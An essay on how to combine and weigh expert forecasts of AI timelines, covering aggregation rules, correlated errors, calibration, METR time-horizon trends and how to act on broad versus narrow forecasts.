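When experts know about different steps in a process, a forecaster should usually combine their estimates in the order the steps happen. If an AI researcher expects a sufficiently capable system in 2032, and an economist expects large economic effects ten years after such a system appears, the combined forecast for those effects is 2042. Averaging 2032 and 2042 to get 2037 would be a mistake, because the two dates are for different events.

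The same method works for whole distributions. Let C be the year in which the capability arrives and L the delay before the effect. The probability of the effect by year t is

P(effect by t) = Σ P(C = c) × P(L ≤ t − c | C = c),

where the sum runs over all the possible years c. As an invented example, suppose the researcher gives three possible dates, and the economist thinks that a delay of 5 years and one of 15 are equally likely, whichever date turns out to be right.

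| Capability arrives | Probability | Effect after 5 years | Effect after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 25% | 2033 | 2043 |
| 2032 | 50% | 2037 | 2047 |
| 2044 | 25% | 2049 | 2059 |

The researcher's mean date for the capability is 2034 and the economist's mean delay is 10 years, so the mean date for the economic effect is 2044. The effect arrives by 2040 only if the capability comes in 2028 or 2032 and the delay is short, which has a probability of 37.5%. The researcher gave the capability itself a 75% chance by 2040, so anyone who used that forecast to predict the economic effect would be twice as confident as they should be.

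Some milestones require several abilities at once. Suppose an AI researcher gives AI an 80% chance of mastering nearly all self-contained mental tasks by 2035, and a psychologist gives it a 40% chance of learning from months of experience by then. If AGI requires both, its probability by 2035 is at most 40%. It is 32% if the two are independent, and could be as low as 20% if success at one makes success at the other less likely. Averaging the two forecasts gives 60%, which is too high if both experts' estimates are right.

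Elga's account of deference helps when an expert states only a final date. His example is a weather forecaster who gives rain a 5% chance without knowing that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. If you trust the forecaster's judgement completely, you should believe what the forecaster would believe after hearing about the clouds. In symbols,

P(H | the adviser's probabilities are P′) = P′(H | X),

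where H is the claim in question and X is what you know and the adviser doesn't. Elga calls such an adviser a guru, and adds that anyone seldom deserves this much trust.

Suppose an economist expects large effects in 2060 because they assume the capability will arrive in 2050. A forecaster with good reason to expect the capability in 2032 should ask what the economist would forecast if it arrived then. The answer may be 2042. It could be later if companies would be less prepared for an early system, or sooner if the system itself would speed up adoption. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked economists such conditional questions. A forecaster who thinks its rapid scenario is much more likely than the economists did can still use their growth forecasts for that scenario.

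Averaging makes sense when several people with similar knowledge estimate the same part of a forecast, such as ten AI researchers forecasting the same milestone. It can also be a reasonable fallback when nobody has explained how they reached their date. But averaging final dates too early discards the part of each forecast that its author knows best, which is the most useful information.

### How many independent opinions there are

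Many people who disagree with you should count for more than one person who does, provided they reached their views independently. Elga accepts that if 99 peers independently assess a question and reach a different answer from yours, their view should swamp yours. Kelly's mathematician consults colleagues separately so that they don't influence one another.

A simple formula shows how much shared errors reduce the value of numbers. Suppose n people's estimates have errors of equal size, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. Their average is as accurate as the average of

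n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates.

| Correlation between errors | 10 people | 100 people | 1,580 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,580 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If forecasters' errors had a correlation of 0.2, surveying all 1,580 AI Impacts respondents would be barely better than surveying 100 of them. Nobody knows the real correlation for AGI dates, because the errors can't be measured yet. But it is unlikely to be near zero, because forecasters read the same papers, use the same models and often know each other. In November 2026, all the AI Futures Project's forecasters moved to a similar view after reading one METR report. Their agreement is some evidence that the report supports that view, but it is weaker than several separate pieces of evidence would be.

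The same problem affects people with long timelines. Many economists draw on the histories of electricity and computers, so if AI spreads in some new way, they could all be wrong for the same reason. A forecaster learns more from one careful person with a different source of evidence than from ten more who have read the same report.

### Modesty and its critics

Gregory Lewis's *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* (2017) goes further than giving equal weight to a few peers. He argues that you should generally adopt something like the consensus of your peers and of those better placed than you, and count your own impression as only one opinion among theirs. His case is partly about track records across many subjects. People who reject an expert consensus usually have reasons that seem good to them, and most are wrong, so thinking you are an exception is weak evidence that you are.

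For timelines, Lewis's argument is a strong reason not to choose the expert group you already agree with. It is less useful for deciding what to believe instead, because the experts have no consensus to adopt. The panel's experts, AI company leaders and AI Futures forecasters could each be the better-informed group. A modest forecaster still has to judge how much each group knows, so two modest forecasters could reach quite different dates.

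Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argues against this kind of modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He says you can sometimes tell from their incentives that experts or institutions are likely to be wrong. If nobody would gain by finding and acting on the right answer, the fact that nobody has adopted a particular answer is weak evidence that it is wrong. He doesn't think outsiders can beat experts everywhere, and he would not expect to outguess the price of a heavily traded stock, because many people have strong reasons to correct mistakes in it.

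Long-range AI forecasting offers little feedback and few rewards for accuracy, so it looks more like the fields Yudkowsky calls inadequate than like the stock market. That is a fair reason to give a survey's median less weight, but it doesn't make a dissenter's forecast any better, since the dissenter gets the same poor feedback. A forecaster can use Yudkowsky's argument to justify thinking independently, but not to justify much confidence in the result.

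A forecaster can accept part of each position. Someone who has spent months studying compute trends may reasonably give their own view of them more weight than a hurried survey answer. But if they haven't studied how quickly hospitals adopt new software, they should defer heavily to experts who have.

### What people do with advice

Psychologists have tested how people use advice on simpler questions. In a typical experiment, participants estimate a quantity, see another person's estimate, and give a final answer. Yaniv and Kleinberger's *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000) found that people gave their own estimate more weight than the advice. They also formed opinions of advisers quickly, and advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one.

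In studies like these, people often move only about 30% of the way toward the advice on average. At that rate, someone who expected AGI in 2032 and heard 2050 would move to 2037, while splitting the difference would take them to 2041. Soll and Larrick's *Strategies for Revising Judgment* (2009) found that people tended to choose either their own estimate or the other person's, although averaging the two was more accurate under a wide range of conditions. Most participants would have done better by always averaging.

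The reason to move toward experts who disagree is mostly arithmetic. The average of two estimates is never off by more years than you would expect from choosing one at random, and it is off by fewer whenever the truth lies between them. Suppose two people say 2030 and 2046, which average to 2038. If the truth is 2036, their errors are 6 and 10 years, an average of 8, while 2038 is off by only 2. If the truth is 2050, their errors are 20 and 4 years, an average of 12, and 2038 is also off by 12.

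Choosing one person's estimate works better than averaging if you can tell who is more accurate and the difference is large enough. That is hard with AI timelines because nobody has a long-range record to compare. The experiments therefore support moving further toward others than feels natural, at least when everyone is forecasting the same milestone. Participants in these experiments were estimating the same quantity, so the results don't support averaging an AI researcher's date for a capability with an economist's date for its effects.

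### Keeping two forecasts

Deferring to other experts may change a forecast only a little. In a forum reply to Ord's essay, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research put perhaps a 25% chance on full automation of AI research and development in less than two and a half years, and 50% in less than five. He wrote that deferring makes his distribution "a bit wider with a correspondingly longer median". Deferring also raises the probability he gives to very short timelines, so he doesn't think it makes much difference either way.

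Greenblatt gives no separate figures for his view after deferring, so readers can't tell whether he moves as far as Elga's rule requires. A small change could be reasonable if he has good independent grounds for trusting researchers who work closely with AI, or if many of the later forecasts he sees concern a harder milestone. It could also reflect the common tendency to discount advice. He acknowledges that his views before and after deferring are hard to separate completely, because his own impression comes partly from talking to many people.

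He usually states probabilities closer to his own impression, to avoid what he calls deference cascades. Suppose four people's independent impressions of when AGI will arrive are 2032, 2040, 2044 and 2048, which average 2041. The first publishes 2032. Each of the others then moves halfway toward the average of the dates already published, giving 2036, 2039 and about 2042. The published dates average 2037, four years earlier than the independent ones, and span 10 years instead of 16. If the four had published in reverse order, the average would have been later than 2041.

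Readers would see four experts who mostly agree and might defer to them again. The forecasters could prevent this by publishing both their independent impressions, which others could combine, and their all-things-considered views, which they would use for their own plans.

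## How wide a forecast should be when experts conflict

A forecaster who gives weight to other people's timelines also has to decide how much to widen their own. Someone who moves their central estimate from 2032 to 2041 after hearing a rival forecast of 2050 could still choose an 80% interval that covers ten years or fifty. Toby Ord argues in his essay for Forethought that lasting disagreement among experts calls for a broad forecast, wherever its centre is.

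### Ord's argument

Ord starts from peer disagreement. If you hold a narrow forecast, you give your epistemic peers very little chance of seeing the question more clearly than you do, though Ord says this "actually happens half the time". He adds that many of these people come from other fields, with evidence and rules of thumb that no single person is well placed to judge, and that many have broad distributions themselves.

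A small calculation shows how much the point about peers demands. Suppose your forecast puts 90% of its probability on a five-year window, and a rival's puts 10% there. If w is your probability that yours is the better forecast, the window should get

0.9w + 0.1(1 − w).

To keep this at 80%, you need w to be 87.5%, or odds of 7 to 1 in your favour. Under Elga's rule, you can claim those odds only if you would have expected to be right in seven out of eight such disagreements before thinking about this one. That may be fair against a survey respondent who spent 15 minutes on the question, but it is much harder to justify against everyone who expects a later date. Ord's argument doesn't require the experts to be your exact equals, because giving the rival forecast even a 20% chance of being the better one lowers the window's probability to 74%.

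Ord's point about other fields is weaker. On the expert panel, economists and computer scientists disagreed mostly within their own fields, so field differences explain little of the conflict. Evidence from several fields could also narrow a forecast, since someone who understood both training runs and corporate adoption would be less uncertain. Ord's point does show that most forecasters can't use all the evidence, so their intervals should be wider. How much wider depends on the milestone. Evidence about adoption matters a lot for predicting when science will double its pace, but much less for predicting when an AI company could do without human researchers.

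Ord's claim that experts have broad distributions is mostly true. In a set of leading estimates that Epoch AI summarised in 2023, every one had at least 50 years between a 10% and a 90% chance of transformative AI. Ord also reproduces three 2023 forecasts, by Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the curves had the same right-skewed shape and overlapped a lot. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also published a broad curve, with a median of 2032, for AI that learns on the job as well as a person does.

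Some of Ord's evidence is weaker. The combined curve from the AI Impacts survey is broad partly because it averages people who disagree, so it would be broad even if each respondent were sure of a different decade. An individual expert's distribution may also be broad because they haven't thought much about the question, in which case others can't infer from it how uncertain the evidence is. Amodei's forecast of early 2025 is a clear exception to the pattern of broad forecasts.

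Ord says one could do a lot worse than mixing the three forecasts from 2023. Mixing them means averaging their probabilities, and this choice greatly affects how wide the combined forecast is.

### Three ways to combine two forecasts

Suppose Fay's median forecast for AGI is 5 years away and Gil's is 25. Both forecasts are lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, with a log standard deviation of 0.8. Each therefore gives about a two-thirds chance that the wait will be within a factor of 2.2 of their median. On the log scale, their disagreement accounts for almost exactly half of the total variance, which is close to the share on the expert panel.

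One way to combine the two is to average their probabilities for each date:

F(t) = ½F_A(t) + ½F_B(t),

where F_A and F_B are Fay's and Gil's probabilities that AGI has arrived within t years. Another is to average their quantiles. If Q(p) is the wait at which a forecast reaches probability p, then on the log scale

ln Q(p) = ½ ln Q_A(p) + ½ ln Q_B(p).

A third way is to multiply their densities and rescale the result so that it adds up to 1:

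f(x) ∝ f_A(x) × f_B(x), with x = ln t.

Multiplying Fay's and Gil's forecasts follows from Bayes' rule if their evidence is independent and both started with a flat prior on log time, meaning that before seeing any evidence they thought a wait of 5 to 10 years was as likely as one of 10 to 20. If they shared a different prior, we have to divide the product by that prior once, because multiplying the forecasts counts it twice.

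| Forecast | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 1.8 years | 5 | 14 | 50% |
| Gil | 9 years | 25 | 70 | 2% |
| Average of probabilities | 2.5 years | 11 | 49 | 26% |
| Average of quantiles | 4 years | 11 | 31 | 16% |
| Product of densities | 5.4 years | 11 | 23 | 8% |

All three combined forecasts have a median of about 11 years, but their ranges differ. Averaging probabilities gives an 80% interval from 2029 to 2076, counting from the start of 2027, while multiplying densities gives one from 2032 to 2050. The chance of AGI within five years differs by a factor of three. Two readers could agree on what Fay and Gil believe and trust them equally, but still disagree about whether to prepare for AGI before 2032 because they combined the forecasts differently.

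Averaging probabilities makes sense when one of the two experts is probably right and nobody can tell which. If Fay thinks skill at self-contained tasks will carry over to whole jobs, and Gil thinks jobs need a kind of learning that nobody has built yet, the truth is unlikely to lie between their views. AGI could well come in 5 years or in 25, so the combined forecast should be wide enough to include both.

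Averaging quantiles is appropriate when experts have much the same information and differ because each interprets it with some error, as when two people extrapolate the same METR data but choose slightly different doubling times. The result also depends on whether one averages years or their logarithms. If one averages years, Fay and Gil's combined median rises to 15 years and the interval runs from 5.4 to 42. Logarithms seem more suitable for a waiting time, because a five-year error matters more in a forecast of 5 years than in one of 25.

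Multiplying densities is appropriate only when the experts have separate evidence about the same date and have both stated its strength correctly. This is rare for AI timelines, because forecasters rely on so many of the same papers and models. The rule also fails when the experts conflict sharply. If Fay and Gil kept their medians but had a log standard deviation of only 0.2, their product would put 80% of its probability between 9.3 and 13.4 years, a range that each of them gives about a 0.1% chance. If two people are that confident and that far apart, at least one has probably made a mistake, and multiplying their forecasts doesn't account for this.

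Even with a log standard deviation of 0.8, if Fay and Gil are both well calibrated, their forecasts should be this far apart about 16% of the time if their errors are independent, and only about 4% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. So the more evidence two experts share, the more a large disagreement suggests that one or both of them is overconfident.

### Whether the experts' own intervals are the right width

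A forecaster is calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time and if their 80% intervals contain the truth 80% of the time. In *Combining Probability Forecasts* (2010), Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is always uncalibrated, and that it is less decisive than the experts' combined information would allow.

Averaging perfectly calibrated forecasts can give a probability that is not extreme enough, because each forecaster may be unsure about something another knows. Suppose two people each toss a coin and look only at their own, and an event happens if both coins land heads. Someone who sees heads says 50%, and someone who sees tails says 0%, so both are perfectly calibrated. Yet the event always happens when their average is 50%, because both coins are heads, and never happens when it is 25%, because one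 coin is tails.

Ville Satopää, Robin Pemantle and Lyle Ungar built a general model of this in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2016), in which forecasters disagree because each has seen a different part of the available information. The best combined forecast is then usually further from the starting probability than the average is, by an amount that depends on how little the forecasters' information overlaps. For a date, the equivalent is a narrower interval than averaging probabilities would give. If AI timeline experts are calibrated and have separate information, Ord's mixture is too broad.

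Experts are often badly calibrated. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of the American stock market from chief financial officers over ten years. The executives' 80% intervals contained the actual return only 36% of the time (*Managerial Miscalibration*, 2013). If the forecasts were centred correctly and followed a bell curve, the intervals would have had to be about 2.7 times as wide to contain the return 80% of the time. Annual stock returns are much easier to check than AGI dates, and the executives had chances to learn from earlier misses, so there is no obvious reason to expect people who forecast AGI to be better calibrated.

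The expert panel's own data also point to overconfidence. For any question with true answer Y, where μᵢ is each panelist's mean forecast and μ̄ is the average of these means,

(Y − μ̄)² = average of (Y − μᵢ)² − variance of the μᵢ.

If panelists were calibrated, their average squared error over many questions would match the variance they stated. The squared error of the panel's average would then equal within-forecaster uncertainty minus between-forecaster disagreement. Murphy and colleagues put these at 49% and 51% of the total, so the difference is about zero, or slightly below it, which is impossible for a squared error. For everyone to be calibrated, the panel's average would therefore have to be almost exactly right almost every time. It was far off on the hard programming problems, where a model soon scored more than twice the median forecast. The typical panelist's interval therefore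 seems too narrow, although the split is only a rough estimate from fitted curves.

How much too narrow the forecast is depends on how correlated the panelists' errors are. If each panelist has a true error variance of V, and any two panelists' errors have a correlation of ρ, then in a large panel the variance of their mean forecasts is (1 − ρ)V and the error variance of the average is ρV. The table is for the case where disagreement and stated uncertainty each make up half of the total variance.

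| Correlation between errors | An expert's own interval should be | The interval from averaging probabilities should be |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 times as wide | 0.35 times as wide |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as wide | 0.7 times as wide |
| 0.67 | 1.7 times as wide | Unchanged |
| 0.8 | 2.2 times as wide | 1.4 times as wide |

Averaging probabilities therefore gives a forecast of about the right width if the correlation between experts' errors is two-thirds. The forecast is too wide if the correlation is lower and too narrow if it is higher. Nobody can measure the correlation for AGI dates yet, but two-thirds is plausible for people who follow the same technology through the same benchmarks, so averaging probabilities is a sensible default. Errors about AGI could be more correlated than the panel's errors, because they depend on whether the current approach to AI continues to work, while the panel's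 questions were mostly about measurable quantities in the next few years.

Ord's own interval runs from 3 to 100 years, with a median of 12. It starts at about the same point as the range given by Fay and Gil's averaged probabilities but ends about twice as late. The late end is harder to support from the forecasts alone, and makes more sense as an allowance for experts being overconfident or for something nobody has thought of.

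### When a narrow forecast can be defended

The simplest defence of a narrow forecast is that little remains to happen. If a quantity grows exponentially and needs n more doublings, each taking between 3 and 7 months, the date it reaches its target can vary by 4n months. That is under half a year for 1.4 doublings, but nearly four years for 11, even if nothing else delays it.

Conditions seemed ideal for the expert panel's forecast of METR's time horizon at the end of 2026. The date was about eight months away, METR would publish the result, and the trend went back to 2019. The Forecasting Research Institute also reported similar medians for the 80% horizon, 3.4 hours among the experts and 3 hours among the public. But after METR's result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos in May, the experts' median would hold only if the record rose by less than 10% in the rest of the year.

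The panel's agreement was misleading because the trend was consistent with very different answers. The experts' median matched a doubling every seven months from the starting figure of 1.5 hours, although several estimates of the recent pace at the time were much faster. Doubling every four months would have given 6.4 hours by the end of December, and doubling every three months would have given 10 hours.

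The measurements were also very noisy. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 70 minutes, with a 95% interval from 27 to 170 minutes. The same model's 50% horizon was about 12 hours, and Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR could hardly put an upper limit on the model's horizon because it had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Lee concluded in April that the apparent acceleration of the previous few months could have been a statistical artefact.

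Allowing roughly for both the noise and the choice of trend would have given an 80% interval of about 2.6 to 13 hours, centred near 6. This fivefold range is only 2.3 doublings, or about nine months of progress at four months per doubling. When a quantity grows fast, a forecaster can be very unsure how large it will be on a given day but fairly sure when it will pass a given threshold. In May, AI needed 1.4 doublings to get from 3.1 hours to 8, which takes 5 to 10 months at the usual rates and 16 months at one doubling a year. Someone could reasonably have forecast that AI would reach 8 hours between autumn 2026 and the end of 2028. The median expert on the panel gave only even odds of reaching it by 2030.

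Even this forecast relies on METR measuring the same thing throughout. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. On 20 November METR updated its plot again, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A forecaster who is right about AI can therefore still miss because METR has changed its measurements. In METR's post on the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

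Equal steps on METR's scale may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, while outside that range difficulty rose at a nearly steady rate. The tenfold step from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than the tenfold step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. By Lee's figures, the time horizon of OpenAI's best model rose from 4 minutes in March 2023 to 40 in December 2024, mostly within the range where difficulty barely changes. This makes the older part of the trend a poorer guide to later doublings, but the fast growth since then more impressive.

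A trend is a better basis for a narrow forecast if it has already predicted results that weren't yet known. METR's trend has a mixed record. Someone who started from o3's horizon of 110 minutes in spring 2025 and assumed a doubling every seven months would have forecast 6 hours for spring 2026. METR then measured at least 16 hours. Growth continued as forecast, but faster, and the forecast put the 16-hour mark about ten months too late. The same proportional error in a ten-year forecast would make the date wrong by many years.

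### From a benchmark to a milestone

Even a precise measurement of the time horizon wouldn't give an equally precise date for AGI, because nobody knows which horizon AGI requires. Lifland and colleagues originally used METR's measurements to forecast when an Automated Coder would arrive, but in August they wrote that it was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred a newer method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

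Data from OpenAI suggest how large the gap between test tasks and real work can be. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The task length at which agents succeed half the time is probably no more than about 3 hours on this work, compared with at least 16 hours on METR's tasks six months earlier. That is a lag of at least 2.4 doublings, or 10 to 17 months if each doubling takes four to seven months.

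If the lag stayed constant, a forecaster could add it and still keep a narrow forecast. Naam argues that it is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. OpenAI's published success rates point to faster progress. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the task length they could handle at that level of success more than doubled in seven months. Both could be true if agents are quickly getting better at tasks they sometimes complete but are slow to become reliable.

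The average also combines very different results for different kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. If AI research depends on the judgement needed for such work, a narrow forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher needs evidence beyond the coding trend that models will soon improve at it.

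### Private evidence

Someone who has seen more than the public can reasonably have a narrower forecast, since Ord's argument is about disagreement between people with similar evidence. METR's report on Anthropic shows that inside information can be valuable. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at the public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the pace of progress, but including Anthropic's unreleased models made the acceleration plain. Outside forecasters had expected less. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, while Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report, put it at 1.5 or more.

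Outsiders can't fully share this advantage. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow further progress, the part that matters most for a narrow forecast. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. Cotra, who works at METR, called for far more concrete evidence. An outsider should move their forecast toward those of people who have seen such data, but keep a wider interval to allow for the chance that the insiders have misread it.

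Lifland and colleagues built their November forecast on METR's published conclusions. They attribute about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI, following METR, which gives an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. They then date the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Central date |
|---|---|
| Their main model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
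| Linear extrapolation of AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much of Anthropic's research AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the speed-up gained per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

These dates span less than a year and a half, but that isn't an 80% interval, because the methods rest on overlapping evidence from one company and a mistake in it could shift several of them together. The earliest date is also the most fragile. To get it, Lifland and colleagues ran their model many times and kept the runs in which AI was already speeding up progress as much as METR estimates. Even in the most aggressive version of the model, a speed-up that large had a probability of under 4%, so the runs they kept are extreme ones. If the model is wrong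 in some other way, those runs may be a poor guide to what comes next. The group looked for the reason the model had made such a speed-up so improbable and reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the speed-up in May to have been only 1.2-fold, the model's date moved later.

Their confidence in August should make readers more careful. The group wrote in that month's update that better modelling and evidence had made them "somewhat more confident". Kokotajlo then gave the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. Less than three months later, they both thought 2027 likely. This shows that better modelling can make a forecaster more confident shortly before new evidence moves the forecast by years, though one surprise doesn't prove that their August intervals were too narrow, since events with a 4% chance do happen.

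The November forecast is also conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development much. Suppose someone gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a 60% chance under that condition, and thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to push it past 2027. The overall chance is then 45%. So a forecast that is narrow without a deliberate slowdown can become fairly broad once the chance of one is included. thezvi, who puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50%, would be surprised "but not shocked" if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown.

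### A broad forecast and a narrow bet

How wide a forecast should be is a separate question from how to act on it. Someone with Ord's distribution can sensibly spend their whole career preparing for AI that arrives in three years, if work on that scenario does enough good. Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in the next five years. Work that helps only if AI arrives in that period would have to do at least four times as much good in that case to match work that helps equally in all later cases.

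Early scenarios may well offer that kind of advantage. Ord agreed in his interview with Wiblin that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, and that it is aimed at the period when society is least prepared. He thinks governments still give early arrival too little weight. In his essay, he compares an official who picks a convenient date from the plausible range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

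The advantage shrinks as more people act on it, because they take the most useful projects first. Suppose a funder divides a budget between early and late scenarios, each doubling of the money spent on a scenario adds the same amount of value, and that amount is L times as large for early scenarios. If p is the probability of early arrival, the best share for early scenarios is

pL / (pL + 1 − p).

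With p at 20%, the share is 20% if L is 1, a third if L is 2, and half if L is 4. Ord similarly suggests hedging, which means putting somewhat more effort into short timelines than their probability alone would warrant. He suspects that people already working on AI risk have gone beyond hedging and are betting on early arrival, though he says it is hard to know what they are all doing.

In reply to the case for short-timelines work, Ord argues that people should form a portfolio by specialising in different time horizons. He rejects general advice to work only on projects that pay off within a year or two. One person can concentrate on the next two years while another builds a research field that will take ten to mature. It would be a mistake for people to treat their chosen horizon as certain, or for everyone to choose the same one. Some projects make sense only on one horizon. Ord told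 Wiblin that a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away, but could be the most important project of all if it were ten years away.

Slow projects lose less value than people often assume. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect. On his forecast, there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option would take 5 to 10 years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time once they account for AI timelines. On Fay's forecast, the book would lose half its value, and on the AI Futures Project's November forecast, it would probably lose more.

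Unlike an individual, a government or a large funder has no colleagues to cover the time horizons it neglects. Thezvi, whose timelines are much shorter than Ord's, still says a plan is not good if it needs the crucial events to happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they come later. He is equally critical of plans that assume there is more time.

People choose what to work on based on how much they can influence a scenario as well as how likely it is, so their work is a poor guide to their forecasts. A funder who spends half the budget on short-timeline scenarios may think they are 50% likely and that money does no more good there than elsewhere, or may think they are 20% likely but that money does four times as much good there. Anyone who pools expert forecasts and counts the second funder as expecting short timelines will include a forecast that the funder doesn't hold.
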